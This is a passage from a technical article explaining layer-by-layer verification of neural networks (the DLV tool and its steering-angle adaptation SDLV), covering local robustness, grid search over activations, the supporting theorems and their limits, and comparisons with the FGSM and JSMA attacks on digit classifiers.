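# Verifying neural networks that output steering angles by layer-by-layer search for counterexamples

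## Networks that steer, and what it means to verify one

Layer-by-layer verification checks whether a small change to an input can make a neural network's decision unsafe. It searches a grid of points around the input, then searches finer grids among the intermediate values that the network computes. Computer scientists at the University of Oxford developed the method for networks that classify images, and a group at Dalian University of Technology in China later adapted it to networks that steer cars. If the search finds no unsafe change and certain conditions hold, both groups conclude that the network is safe around that input. The main question about the method is whether those conditions hold for a real steering network.

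### NVIDIA's steering network

The usual example of a network that steers was built at the chip maker NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). It computes a steering command directly from the pixels of one forward-facing camera's image. This is "end to end" because no separate program finds the lane markings or plans a path in between. For training data, the team mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded the images together with the human driver's steering, collecting about 72 hours by late March 2016. Training adjusted the network's parameters (its internal weights) to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. A driver who stays in the lane never shows how to get back into it, so the team also added shifted and rotated images, each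 with a command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, rather than a steering angle. On a straight road, r is infinite but 1/r is zero. The output is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. Either quantity can be calculated from the other using the car's geometry, and the people who later tried to verify this design call the output a steering angle throughout.

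The network has nine layers. The first normalises the image by a rule that training does not change. The next five are convolutional. Each slides small windows of weights, called kernels, across its input and computes a number at each position, so the same weights are used across the whole input. The kernels in the first three convolutional layers are 5×5 and move two pixels at a time, while those in the last two are 3×3 and move one pixel at a time. The final three layers are fully connected, meaning that each neuron uses every value from the previous layer, and they lead to the single output. The network has about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections, which is small by present standards.

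A later NVIDIA paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), describes the same nine layers under the name PilotNet. Its designers intended the convolutional layers to extract features of the road and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but both this paper and the 2016 one acknowledge that end-to-end training leaves no firm boundary between the two jobs. This makes verification awkward because there is no lane detector to check separately. Only the input image and the steering command have a meaning that an engineer can write a requirement about.

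### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most popular function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and all constants set to zero. For the input (0, 1), the sums in the first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 1). The sums in the second hidden layer are 3, −2 and 8, which become (3, 0, 8).

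Each of these lists is an activation, the vector of neuron values that an input produces in a given layer. The input itself is the activation in layer 0. Because ReLU sets every negative sum to zero, different inputs can produce the same activation. A search inside the network must account for this when it maps an activation it finds back to an image.

Classifiers and steering networks differ in their last layer. A classifier has one output neuron per label, and its decision is the label whose neuron has the largest value. A steering network is a regression network, so its output number is itself the decision. It is easy to tell when a classifier's decision has changed, because the label is either the same or different. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the layer-by-layer method, uses this to define safety, requiring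 that every point near the original receive the same class.

Under that definition, a steering network would fail if its output moved from 3.00 to 3.01 degrees. Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021), who adapted the method in *SDLV*, point out that different drivers choose different angles on the same stretch of road, and that the safe choices fill a continuous range. Someone therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest deviation that still counts as safe. Verification will report harmless wobbles as failures if the tolerance is too tight and miss dangerous swerves if it is too loose.

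### Safety around one image

Small changes to an image can cause large errors. The survey by Huang and colleagues shows a picture of a green traffic light that a state-of-the-art network classified as red after a single pixel was changed. It also cites an end-to-end driving controller that turned left instead of right after researchers added artificial rain to the scene. The literature calls such inputs adversarial examples, although they can arise without anyone planning them. A more neutral term is counterexample, which is an input whose output violates the safety condition.

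The corresponding safety property is local robustness. Choose one image x and a region around it, in which every image looks to a human like the same scene. A steering network with output f is locally robust at x if, for every image y in the region,

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ t,

where t is the tolerance. This is a modest property. *Robust* does not mean *right*: a network that steers towards the ditch at x, and steers just as steadily towards the ditch throughout the region, satisfies the formula. A verifier must either assume that the original output was correct or compare the outputs with an angle that a human has supplied.

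The guarantee is also local, covering only a particular input and its surroundings. An early blog post about the Oxford method, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, criticizes it because it cannot check whether a classifier withstands all perturbations below a certain size. The criticism is fair, and the limitation matters more for driving than for photographs. NVIDIA's system runs at 30 frames per second, so it processes 108,000 images in an hour of driving, and a proof of local robustness covers one of them and its near neighbours.

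To say how near, one needs a distance between images. Treat an image as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and subtract one list from the other. Three distances are common:

- L1 (Manhattan) adds up the absolute differences.
- L2 (Euclidean) takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L-infinity (Chebyshev) takes the largest single difference.

The three distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 135×240 pixels, the size that Wu and colleagues used, has 97,200 values. Brightening every value by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of about 3.1 and an L1 distance of 972. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. The brightening is therefore a hundred times smaller than the single change by L-infinity, but nearly a thousand times larger by L1. A claim that a network is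 safe "within distance 1" means little unless it names the distance. None of the three closely tracks human perception. Rain alters many pixels, some of them by a lot, so a region small enough to exclude other scenes will usually exclude the same scene in the rain.

### Testing, falsification and verification

Bojarski and colleagues tested their network in simulation and on the road. In simulation, they replayed about 100 miles of recorded road and counted an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. They scored each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90% autonomy. On a real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads, and it covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without intervention. These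 are good results for a first system, but they cover only the images the cameras happened to capture. Their conclusion lists finding "methods to verify the robustness" among the work still to do.

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Wu and colleagues report that DeepTest, which applies nine transformations such as blur, fog and rotation to road images, found thousands of erroneous steering decisions. A single genuine failure is enough to show that a network is unsafe, and showing this with a counterexample is called falsification. But a test that finds no failure doesn't show that the network is safe on untried inputs. Verification aims to prove that it is safe on all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

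A toy network helps with the vocabulary. Let its only input be a brightness x between 0 and 1, and let three ReLU neurons produce a steering angle in degrees:

f(x) = 500·ReLU(x − 0.54) − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.55) + 500·ReLU(x − 0.56).

The angle is zero except for a spike between x = 0.54 and x = 0.56, which peaks at 5 degrees when x = 0.55. Suppose the original input is x = 0.5, the region is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and the tolerance is 2 degrees. Tests at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all give an angle of zero, but a test at 0.55 falsifies the network because 5 degrees exceeds the tolerance.

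A verifier is **sound** if it never returns "safe" when the region contains a counterexample. A program that tried the three points above and then returned "safe" would be unsound. Another program might bound each term of the formula separately. On this region the terms lie between 0 and 30, between −50 and 0, and between 0 and 20, so the angle must lie between −50 and 50. These bounds are very wide, but they always contain the true angle, so a program that returns "safe" only when its bounds fit within the tolerance is sound.

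A verifier is **complete** if, given enough time, it always answers either "safe" or with a real counterexample. If the tolerance is raised to 6 degrees, the toy network becomes safe, but the program with the wide bounds still cannot prove it, so that program is sound but not complete. A complete program for this network would use the fact that f consists of straight pieces, so its extremes lie at the ends of the region or at the kinks. Evaluating f at 0.4, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.6 is then enough to decide whether the network is safe, whatever the tolerance.

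Huang and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" differently in the original paper. They call their layer-by-layer propagation sound, and complete if the search steps are fine enough. In the sense used here, soundness depends on how fine the steps are, because the search can miss a spike like the one above if it falls between two grid points.

A **Lipschitz constant** is a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. The steepest slope of the toy network is 500 degrees per unit of brightness, so K = 500. (With more than one input, K also depends on the choice of distance.) Knowing K lets us bound the output between the points where we evaluate the network. If we evaluate f at intervals of 0.002, every point of the region is within 0.001 of an evaluated one, so its angle is within half a degree of a known value. That is enough to prove the network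 safe at a tolerance of 6 degrees. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska also conclude that because the network is Lipschitz continuous, its output takes every value between its lowest and its highest. Checking a steering network's local robustness therefore only requires finding the smallest and largest angles over the region.

Many verifiers, including the Oxford tool, use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for part of the work. The solver takes a logical formula, for example one about real numbers and inequalities, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. If the formula describes a point in the region whose output breaks the safety condition, any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and a proof that none exist is a proof of safety.

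### From robot arms to classifiers to steering

Researchers checked continuous outputs before the layer-by-layer method existed. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella used a constraint solver to check that a network's output, the position of a robot arm, stayed within a specified range. Huang and colleagues note that this approach worked with only six neurons.

Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu posted their method in October 2016, six months after NVIDIA's paper, and named their tool DLV, for Deep Learning Verification. The conference version, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017), appeared at Computer Aided Verification in Heidelberg the following July. The researchers give end-to-end controllers for self-driving cars as a motivation and cite NVIDIA's network, but they test only networks that classify points on either side of a curve, handwritten digits, small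 colour photographs, German traffic signs and images from ImageNet's thousand classes. They say that the approach generalises to other types of networks, but they report no experiment on a network with a continuous output.

In 2021, Huihui Wu and her colleagues introduced SDLV ("Steering with DLV"), to their knowledge the first automated tool for verifying steering angle safety. It keeps DLV's layer-by-layer search for counterexamples but, instead of comparing labels, tests whether two steering angles belong to the same class. In a follow-up that appeared online in January 2023, *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving Cars Using Convex Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues call this test too coarse and imprecise for avoiding collisions. They replace it with an interval of safe angles computed from the positions of the obstacles around the car.

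## Searching a region for counterexamples within one layer

DLV, the Oxford tool, works on one image and one layer at a time. It takes the image's activation in that layer, draws a box around it, lays a grid over the box, and checks whether the network gives every grid point the same class as the original image. The procedure is the same in the input layer, where the grid points are altered images, and in a hidden layer, where they are altered lists of neuron values.

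### The box and its grid

If every neuron in the layer could vary, the box would be far too big to search. In the digit classifier that Huang and colleagues tested, the first layer alone has 21,632 neurons. DLV therefore varies only the neurons whose activations are furthest from the layer's average and keeps the rest at their original values. The user sets how many neurons vary.

In the small network from the survey by Huang and colleagues, the second hidden layer had the activation (3, 0, 8), whose average is about 3.67. The three neurons lie 0.67, 3.67 and 4.33 from that average. If the user asks for two neurons, DLV selects the third and the second, which are farthest from the average. A neuron with zero activation can be selected because only this distance counts.

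Huang and colleagues reason that extreme values carry the most explicit knowledge about an image, so changing them is most likely to change the class. They also tried selecting neurons by derivatives and found it less effective. By selecting neurons with extreme values, they often found a counterexample quickly while considering only a dozen neurons in a network with thousands.

The rule is much less useful for showing that a network is safe, because a search that finds no counterexample covers only the neurons whose values it changed. For one small colour photograph, the number of neurons selected in the first hidden layer was raised in stages from 25 to 145. Only the search with 145 neurons found a counterexample, which the network classified as a truck. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, one street sign was reported safe with 20,000 of the second layer's 3,211,264 neurons selected, which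 left more than 99% of them unchanged.

Each selected neuron p has a span s, which is the size of one step, and a number m, which is how many steps it may take in either direction. If α(p) is the neuron's original value, the region allows it any value in the interval

[α(p) − m·s, α(p) + m·s].

A manipulation moves each selected neuron by −s, 0 or +s, and must move at least one of them. With d selected neurons, there are 3^d − 1 possible manipulations.

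In the three-neuron example with s = 1 and m = 2, the second neuron can take values from −2 to 2 and the third from 6 to 10, while the first stays at 3. Plotting the second neuron horizontally and the third vertically gives a five-by-five grid of 25 points, with the original activation (0, 8) in the centre. Each of the eight manipulations moves the activation one step left, right, up, down or along a diagonal.

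Two of the five columns give the second neuron a negative value, which a ReLU neuron never outputs. No image produces those points, so a change of class there isn't a counterexample. To confirm a counterexample, DLV has to work back through the earlier layers and find an image that produces the point where the class changes.

The box should contain only activations that a person would want the network to classify like the original, because otherwise a change of class is not an error. Huang and colleagues assume this but admit that such a region is difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely. A person cannot tell from a list of hidden neuron values whether it still depicts the same thing. In practice, the settings determine the box, and a person can only inspect the images after the search finds them. Some of those images differ visibly from the originals.

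### Ladders

The theory behind the search describes it in terms of paths called ladders. A ladder starts at the original activation and applies one manipulation after another, never visiting the same point twice, until the next manipulation would leave the region. On the 25-point grid, the points (0, 8), (1, 8) and (2, 8) form a ladder, because another step to the right would take the second neuron to 3. Other ladders zigzag through much of the grid before ending.

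A set of ladders is complete if it contains every possible continuation. For each point a ladder reaches and each manipulation available there, the set includes a ladder that follows the same route to that point and then applies that manipulation. Together, the ladders form a tree whose nodes are activations and whose branches are manipulations. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, calls this structure a search tree.

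Completeness concerns the grid points, but most of the region lies between them. Huang and colleagues therefore assign each manipulation a rectangle whose opposite corners are the start and end of the move. A diagonal move on the two-neuron grid gives one full cell, while a sideways move gives only a line because its rectangle has no height. A set of ladders is covering if the rectangles of all its moves together fill the region. King's moves do this, but if the search could change only one neuron at a time, it would still visit all 25 points and leave the inside of every cell uncovered.

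The code in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* checks fewer points by varying one neuron at a time while keeping the others at their original values. On the 25-point grid, it would check a cross of nine points. With 150 neurons and one step each way, it checks 301 points, while the full grid has 3^150, or about 4 × 10^71. However, it cannot find a counterexample that requires two neurons to change together.

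To define when a search has found no counterexamples, Huang and colleagues adapt total variation, a mathematical measure of how much a function goes up and down. They count the changes of class along a ladder. If the classes of its points are cat, cat, dog, cat, the count is two. The total variation of the region is the largest count on any ladder, and a region where it is zero is a **0-variation**. Every ladder starts at the original activation, so in a 0-variation every point on every ladder has the original class. On the small grid, 25 checks are enough to establish this, however many ladders run through its points.

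If the region is a 0-variation for a complete and covering set of ladders, Huang and colleagues call the network safe with respect to the manipulations. The search can check this property, but people want the whole region to be safe, including everything between the grid points.

### Two theorems and the size of the step

By Theorem 1 in the DLV paper, if the whole region is safe, then the network is safe with respect to any set of manipulations. This is because ladders visit only points in the region, all of which have the original class if the region is safe. Conversely, if the search finds a point with a different class, the region is unsafe within that layer, no matter how coarse the grid was.

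By Theorem 2, if the network is safe with respect to a set of minimal manipulations, then the whole region is safe, not only the grid.

A manipulation from activation a to activation b is minimal if it cannot be split into two finer steps, from a to some point y and from y to b, where y's class differs from those of both a and b. The classes of a and b may still differ, since comparing the two end points would reveal this. Minimality only rules out a class change that appears after a and has disappeared again by b.

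To prove Theorem 2, let y be any activation in the region. The ladders cover the region, so y lies in the rectangle of some move from a to b. The search has found no change of class on any ladder, so a and b both have the original class. If y had a different class, it would differ in class from both a and b, and the move would not be minimal. So y has the original class.

The result therefore depends on the step size, and Huang and colleagues give an example where it is too large. They trained a small network to classify points as above or below a curve, with more than 99% accuracy. For the input (3.59, 1.11) they set s = 1 and m = 1, so the box runs from 2.59 to 4.59 in one direction and from 0.11 to 2.11 in the other. The network puts all nine grid points in the same class, so by definition it is safe with respect to these manipulations. But the box also contains points of the other class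 that the grid misses. DLV finds one only after it moves to the first hidden layer and searches a finer grid there.

The toy steering network exceeded its tolerance of 2 degrees only between x = 0.544 and x = 0.556, so any grid with steps smaller than 0.012 would have been fine enough to catch the error. We can easily work this out because we have the network's formula. With a trained network, we don't know the width of the narrowest unsafe patch, and finding such patches is the purpose of the search. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that determining whether a set of manipulations is minimal is generally intractable for a large network.

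In the input layer, a search can cover every digital image in a region by changing pixels one unit at a time, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues describe this search as exhaustive but impractical. If each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit can stay the same or change by one unit in either direction, there are about 10^374 images to check. Later work derives a sufficiently small step from a Lipschitz constant instead.

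Surveys disagree about what DLV guarantees. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, which shares an author with the DLV paper, the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that too coarse a grid loses precision and misses violations, and that even soundness is hard to guarantee. The first claim is correct if the manipulations are minimal. But the warning applies better to the published experiments, because they all began with a span of 1.0 and nobody established that this was small enough.

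### Features, and one path or many

Even a coarse grid with hundreds of dimensions is too large to search in full. DLV therefore divides the selected neurons into disjoint groups, which Huang and colleagues call features. If the n groups are independent and contain d1, …, dn neurons, one problem of size 2^(d1+…+dn) becomes n problems of sizes 2^d1, …, 2^dn.

Each group had five neurons in all the image experiments. The digit classifier had 150 selected neurons with three possible values each, which gives 30 grids of 243 points. The total is 7,290 points, compared with 4 × 10^71 in the full grid.

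This large reduction in the search depends on the assumption that the groups are independent. Huang and colleagues defend it by arguing that one can treat the shapes of a dog's eyes and ears in a photograph as independent features. They add that features become more explicit, and therefore more independent, in the hidden layers. But DLV forms the groups by distance from the average, the same rule it used to select the neurons, rather than by identifying features such as eyes or ears. That rule doesn't ensure that two groups affect the class independently. There is good reason to expect that they interact, because a classifier combines evidence from different parts of an image.

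Searching groups of neurons separately can miss a counterexample. Suppose that two neurons a and b, in different groups, both start at 0 and can move to −1 or 1, and that the class changes when a + b exceeds 1.5. Moving either neuron alone never takes the sum above 1, but moving both can take it to 2. If the search returns a to 0 before it moves b, it will find nothing, even though the grid's corner point (1, 1) is a counterexample. A finer step would not help, because the search would still move a and b separately. Theorem 2 assumes a complete tree of ladders, and a search that treats the groups as independent leaves most of that tree unexplored.

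DLV can use single-path search, which takes the features in a fixed order, or multi-path search, which tries many orders. Single-path search evidently keeps some changes as it goes, because Huang and colleagues report that most digits changed class after changes to at most 100 values in the first layer, and some after at most 30, far more than one group of five. If the features were independent, the order would make no difference and one path would be enough.

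Since there are too many orders to try them all, multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It builds up a small part of the tree over many rounds. In each round the program:

1. starts at the original activation and follows branches that have either done well so far or had few visits;
2. adds a new node where it leaves the part of the tree already built;
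3. continues from there with random moves until it finds a counterexample or leaves the region;
4. records the result at every node it passed on the way.

Over time the program spends more of its rounds on promising branches, without abandoning the others completely. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes a version that stores the accumulated reward, the number of visits and the best input found so far at each node. This version converges to the best solution once it has explored the whole tree, which isn't feasible for a tree of realistic size.

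*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) extended this kind of search beyond DLV and recast it as a two-player game. The first player chooses a feature of the image, and the second chooses which of its pixels to change and whether to raise or lower them. The features come from SIFT, a standard algorithm that picks out conspicuous patches of an image without access to the network. The reward is the inverse of the distance from the original image, so the nearest counterexamples score highest. The user can stop the game at any time and take the best result so far. With one minute per image, the method was competitive with existing attacks, and on some large networks it found counterexamples in less than a second. If the user stops the search before it finds a counterexample, however, the result is no stronger evidence of safety than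 passing an ordinary test.

### DLV compared with two attacks

In the 2017 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two attacks, methods for finding counterexamples that are not meant to prove safety. Both use gradients, which measure how much an output changes in response to a small change in each pixel.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, computes the gradient of the network's error and moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the error. For an image x and an error J, the altered image is

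x + ε · sign(∇J(x)).

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2015, uses derivatives of the network's outputs to find the most influential pixels, then changes them. Huang and colleagues point out that FGSM, even when repeated, follows a single ladder without branches. FGSM does not cover the region, so its failure to find a counterexample does not prove that the region contains none.

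They ran the methods on 500 randomly chosen images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. DLV's success rate, the share of images for which it found a misclassification, depended heavily on how many neurons it could change:

| Method | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DLV | 75 neurons | 52.3% |
| DLV | 150 neurons | 79% |
| DLV | 450 neurons | 98% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% |
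| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% |

Where JSMA, DLV and FGSM had similar success rates, at 97% or more, JSMA's counterexamples were on average the closest to the original images. DLV's were closer than FGSM's in both L1 and L2 distance. A small distance is usually an advantage because the image looks less altered, but Huang and colleagues mention that such counterexamples may be less likely to fool a second network.

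As an attack, DLV was competitive in 2017 but not the best of the three, since JSMA succeeded slightly more often and made smaller changes. These results are now mainly of historical interest. On the tool's code page, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask users to install Python 2.7 and version 1.2.2 of the neural network library Keras, because the software does not work well with Keras 2.

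The DLV figures also show that finding no counterexample in a small region can mean little. DLV found none for 47.7% of the digits when it searched with 75 neurons, but that share fell to 2% with 450 neurons. So for at least 45% of the digits, only the larger search found a counterexample. The smaller search covered a smaller box, which may have been safe, but the experiment cannot settle this because it counts only the counterexamples that each method found. The experiment is good evidence that DLV can falsify a digit classifier, but it does not measure how often a region is safe when DLV finds nothing in it.

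## Carrying the search from one layer to the next

When DLV finds no counterexample in one layer, it moves to the next layer and searches again on a finer grid. Huang and colleagues cannot show that the first grid's steps were minimal, so they offer this finer search as a partial remedy.

DLV could also refine the grid without leaving the input layer. Huang and colleagues search deeper layers because earlier researchers observed that a network's layers gradually turn an image into a representation in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. If so, changing a few neurons in a deep layer should affect the class more than changing a few pixels.

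### The procedure

The user picks a starting layer, which can be the input layer or a hidden one. Algorithm 1 in the DLV paper then works through the layers, doing the following in each layer k:

1. DLV chooses a region around the image's activation. Except in the starting layer, this region must cover the region from layer k−1.
2. It chooses a set of manipulations. Except in the starting layer, sequences of these must reproduce every manipulation from layer k−1.
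3. It searches the region for a change of class.
4. If it finds one, it reports a counterexample. Otherwise it reports that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and continues to layer k+1.

The procedure stops at a layer chosen in advance or when time runs out, so one run can report "safe" for several layers before it finds a counterexample in a deeper one. Each "safe" result applies only to the grid in that layer.

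### Covering the earlier region

Suppose layer k−1 has a single neuron, u, whose original value is 0 and which may vary from −1 to 1 in steps of 1. Layer k also has a single neuron, v = ReLU(2u + 1), whose original value is 1. As u rises from −1 to 1, v rises from 0 to 3. DLV's boxes are centered on the original value, so the smallest box for v that contains all these values runs from −1 to 3.

In general, let φₖ be the function that computes the activation in layer k from the one in layer k−1, and let Rₖ be the region in layer k. The preimage φₖ⁻¹(Rₖ) is the set of all activations in layer k−1 that φₖ sends into Rₖ. The covering condition is

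Rₖ₋₁ ⊆ φₖ⁻¹(Rₖ).

Each region must also contain the original activation. Huang and colleagues state the condition using a separate backward mapping, ψₖ, which they take to be the inverse of φₖ. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so it has no ordinary inverse, and "inverse" here has to mean the preimage.

If the condition holds and all of Rₖ is safe, then all of Rₖ₋₁ is safe. For any activation a in Rₖ₋₁, the condition puts φₖ(a) in Rₖ, where every activation has the original class. The later layers compute the class from φₖ(a) alone, so a also has the original class.

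A counterexample in Rₖ does not necessarily show that Rₖ₋₁ is unsafe. The preimage of Rₖ can be larger than Rₖ₋₁, so the counterexample may come only from activations outside Rₖ₋₁. Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, calls such counterexamples spurious and warns that DLV must check each one at the input layer.

### Reproducing the earlier steps

The grid for u has three points, −1, 0 and 1. Moving u from 0 to 1 takes v from 1 to 3, which DLV can reproduce with two steps of size 1. Moving u from 0 to −1 takes v from 1 to 0, which needs one step. On the way from 1 to 3, the search in layer k checks v = 2, which corresponds to u = 0.5, a point that is not on the grid for u. If the class changes only when u is between 0.4 and 0.6, the search in layer k finds the change that the search in layer k−1 missed.

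To define this for any layer, let a be an activation in layer k−1, and let δ(a) be the result of applying a manipulation δ to it. The manipulation is refinable in layer k if there is a sequence of activations b₀, b₁, …, bⱼ in that layer such that

b₀ = φₖ(a) and bⱼ = φₖ(δ(a)),

and each activation after b₀ results from applying one of layer k's manipulations to the one before. The manipulations in layer k are a **refinement by layer** if this holds for every activation in Rₖ₋₁ and every manipulation available there.

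By Theorem 3 in the DLV paper, if the manipulations in layer k are a refinement by layer and the network is safe with respect to them, then it is also safe with respect to the manipulations in layer k−1. If a and δ(a) had different classes, so would φₖ(a) and φₖ(δ(a)). The sequence b₀, …, bⱼ connects them, so the class would have to change at some step along it, and an exhaustive search in layer k would find that change.

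This argument holds only if the whole sequence stays inside Rₖ, because the search stops following a ladder once it leaves that region. The definition of refinable allows the sequence to go anywhere in layer k, but the formula that DLV gives its solver restricts it to Rₖ.

### The chain of implications

Theorem 3 compares one grid with another, so it can never show that the points between the grid points are safe. That takes Theorem 2, which requires minimal manipulations. Huang and colleagues combine the results into a chain that leads from a search in layer k back to the image:

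- the grid in layer k is safe;
- so, if the manipulations in layer k are minimal, all of Rₖ is safe;
- so, by the covering condition, all of Rₖ₋₁ is safe;
- and so on, layer by layer, until all of R₀, the region around the image itself, is safe.

Only one layer needs minimal manipulations. The coarse grids in earlier layers do not weaken the proof, because the covering condition alone is enough to extend the result back through them. The steps get finer in deeper layers, but not necessarily minimal. Huang and colleagues note that in discrete settings, where values change in whole units, steps cannot be refined below one unit.

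In a classifier's output layer, the step size no longer matters. The class is the label with the largest output, so the outputs that give one class form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. If every corner of a box has the original class, so does every point in the box. DLV's search sometimes reaches the output layer. For handwritten digits with up to 40 neurons changed in the first layer, Huang and colleagues report that DLV checked the entire network and gave a result of "safe" for every layer from the first onwards.

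This would be a proof for the first layer's region if the covering condition held for all neurons in every later layer. But DLV's boxes vary only selected neurons, and changing one neuron usually shifts many in the next layer. A box that keeps the unselected neurons at their original values cannot contain those shifted activations.

### Choosing the next neurons and steps

After the starting layer, DLV chooses neurons by their connections as well as their distance from the average. For each neuron selected in layer k−1, it selects the neuron furthest from layer k's average among those in layer k that use the earlier neuron's value. Each selected neuron leads to at most one in the next layer, so the number selected cannot grow.

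The rule suits convolutional layers, where each neuron receives values from a small window. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, so the formula as Huang and colleagues write it would select the same neuron every time. DLV evidently avoids this, because in their two-dimensional example it selects two neurons in a fully connected layer.

DLV then enlarges the box from a small initial size until the SMT solver Z3 confirms the covering condition. Huang and colleagues note that a large enough box always exists. Next, DLV adjusts the span s, the size of one step, until the manipulations refine those of the previous layer.

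They found that requiring exact refinement easily led to overly small spans, which made the search take an unacceptable amount of computation. For example, if one earlier manipulation shifts a neuron by 0.5 and another by 0.37, the largest span that reproduces both exactly is 0.01. A box extending 0.5 in each direction then has 101 grid values per neuron. A group of five neurons has about 10.5 billion grid points, compared with 243 when each neuron takes three values.

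ReLU makes this harder because the definition covers every activation in the earlier region, not only the grid points. In the example with v = ReLU(2u + 1), moving u from −0.8 to 0.2 shifts v by 1.4, while moving it from −0.7 to 0.3 shifts v by 1.6. The shift varies continuously with the starting point, so no fixed step reproduces all of these shifts exactly.

DLV therefore uses a weaker condition with a precision ε, which the user sets. The sequence no longer has to land exactly on φₖ(δ(a)). It is enough that

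- φₖ(δ(a)) lies in the rectangle between the last two activations, bⱼ₋₁ and bⱼ, and
- the Euclidean distance between bⱼ₋₁ and bⱼ is at most ε.

With steps of 1 and ε = 1, DLV can now handle the move that takes v from 0 to 1.4, using the sequence 0, 1, 2, whose last step passes over 1.4. To check the condition, Z3 must confirm that a suitable sequence of at most h steps exists for every activation in the earlier region and every manipulation there. DLV automatically adjusts h and the spans until the condition holds.

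Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in the two-dimensional example and to 1.0 in all the image experiments. A step that moves each of d neurons by a span s has length s√d. With ε = 1.0, the span can therefore be at most about 0.45 when all five neurons in a group have to move.

Theorem 3 no longer follows under the weaker condition. If the example neuron were v = ReLU(1.4u + 1), moving u from 0 to 1 would take v from 1 to 2.4. A search of layer k in steps of 1 would check v = 1, 2 and 3. If the class changes only when v is between 2.3 and 2.5, that search misses the change, while the search on the coarse grid in layer k−1 finds it at u = 1. DLV would still report this counterexample if it had searched layer k−1 first. But a "safe" result in layer k no longer implies one in layer k−1, and Kwiatkowska accordingly lists the precision parameter among the heuristics that help the method scale. In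 their survey, Huang and colleagues omit the precision parameter and describe the solver as ensuring that robustness in a deeper layer implies robustness in a shallower one.

### Finding an image for a hidden activation

DLV needs the class of each grid point. For a point in a hidden layer, it works backwards one layer at a time, searching for an image that produces that point, then runs the network on the image. If a layer is piecewise linear (made of flat pieces, like ReLU), DLV gives the equations to Z3. If the layer uses sigmoid functions, which are smooth S-shaped curves, DLV applies their inverse directly.

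Each ReLU neuron gives the solver a simple constraint. If its value is positive, the weighted sum before ReLU must equal that value. If its value is zero, the sum can be zero or any negative number, so many solutions may exist. If the search has moved the neuron to a negative value, there is no solution. In a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each small block, one value in the block must equal the output and the others can be anything that does not exceed it.

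Huang and colleagues point out that when several images produce the same activation in layer k, any of them can be used. The later layers depend only on that activation, so the network assigns all those images the same class.

Sometimes there is no such image, and DLV discards the grid point. Discarding it is right for falsification, but it weakens the argument for safety. Theorem 2 covers the space between two grid points when DLV has checked the class at both. If DLV discards one of them, an activation in between can have a different class, and an image can produce that activation even though none produces the discarded point.

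Unreachable points are common in wide layers. In the digit classifier's first layer, the activations that images can produce form a surface of at most 784 dimensions, one per pixel, in a space of 21,632 dimensions. If DLV moves one neuron by 1 and requires all the others to keep their values, usually no image will produce exactly those activations.

The solver is much more likely to find an image if it matches only the selected neurons and lets the others change. But then two images that match the same grid point can have different classes, so checking one does not rule out a counterexample among the others. Any counterexample found this way is still genuine in the sense that the network gives that image a different class.

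For a counterexample b in layer k, DLV must still find an image that both produces b and lies in R₀, the region around the original image. If the search starts in a hidden layer and the user has specified no R₀, Huang and colleagues check only that some image produces b and receives a different class. All their image experiments started in a hidden layer, the second for ImageNet and the first for the other collections. No limit on pixel changes therefore applied, which helps explain why some counterexamples differ visibly from the originals.

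### The two-dimensional example

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on the network that classifies points as above or below a curve. It has two inputs, three fully connected hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points.

The search starts in the input layer with the nine-point grid around (3.59, 1.11). This grid misses the points of the other class inside the square [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11], so DLV reports that the network is safe with respect to these manipulations and continues.

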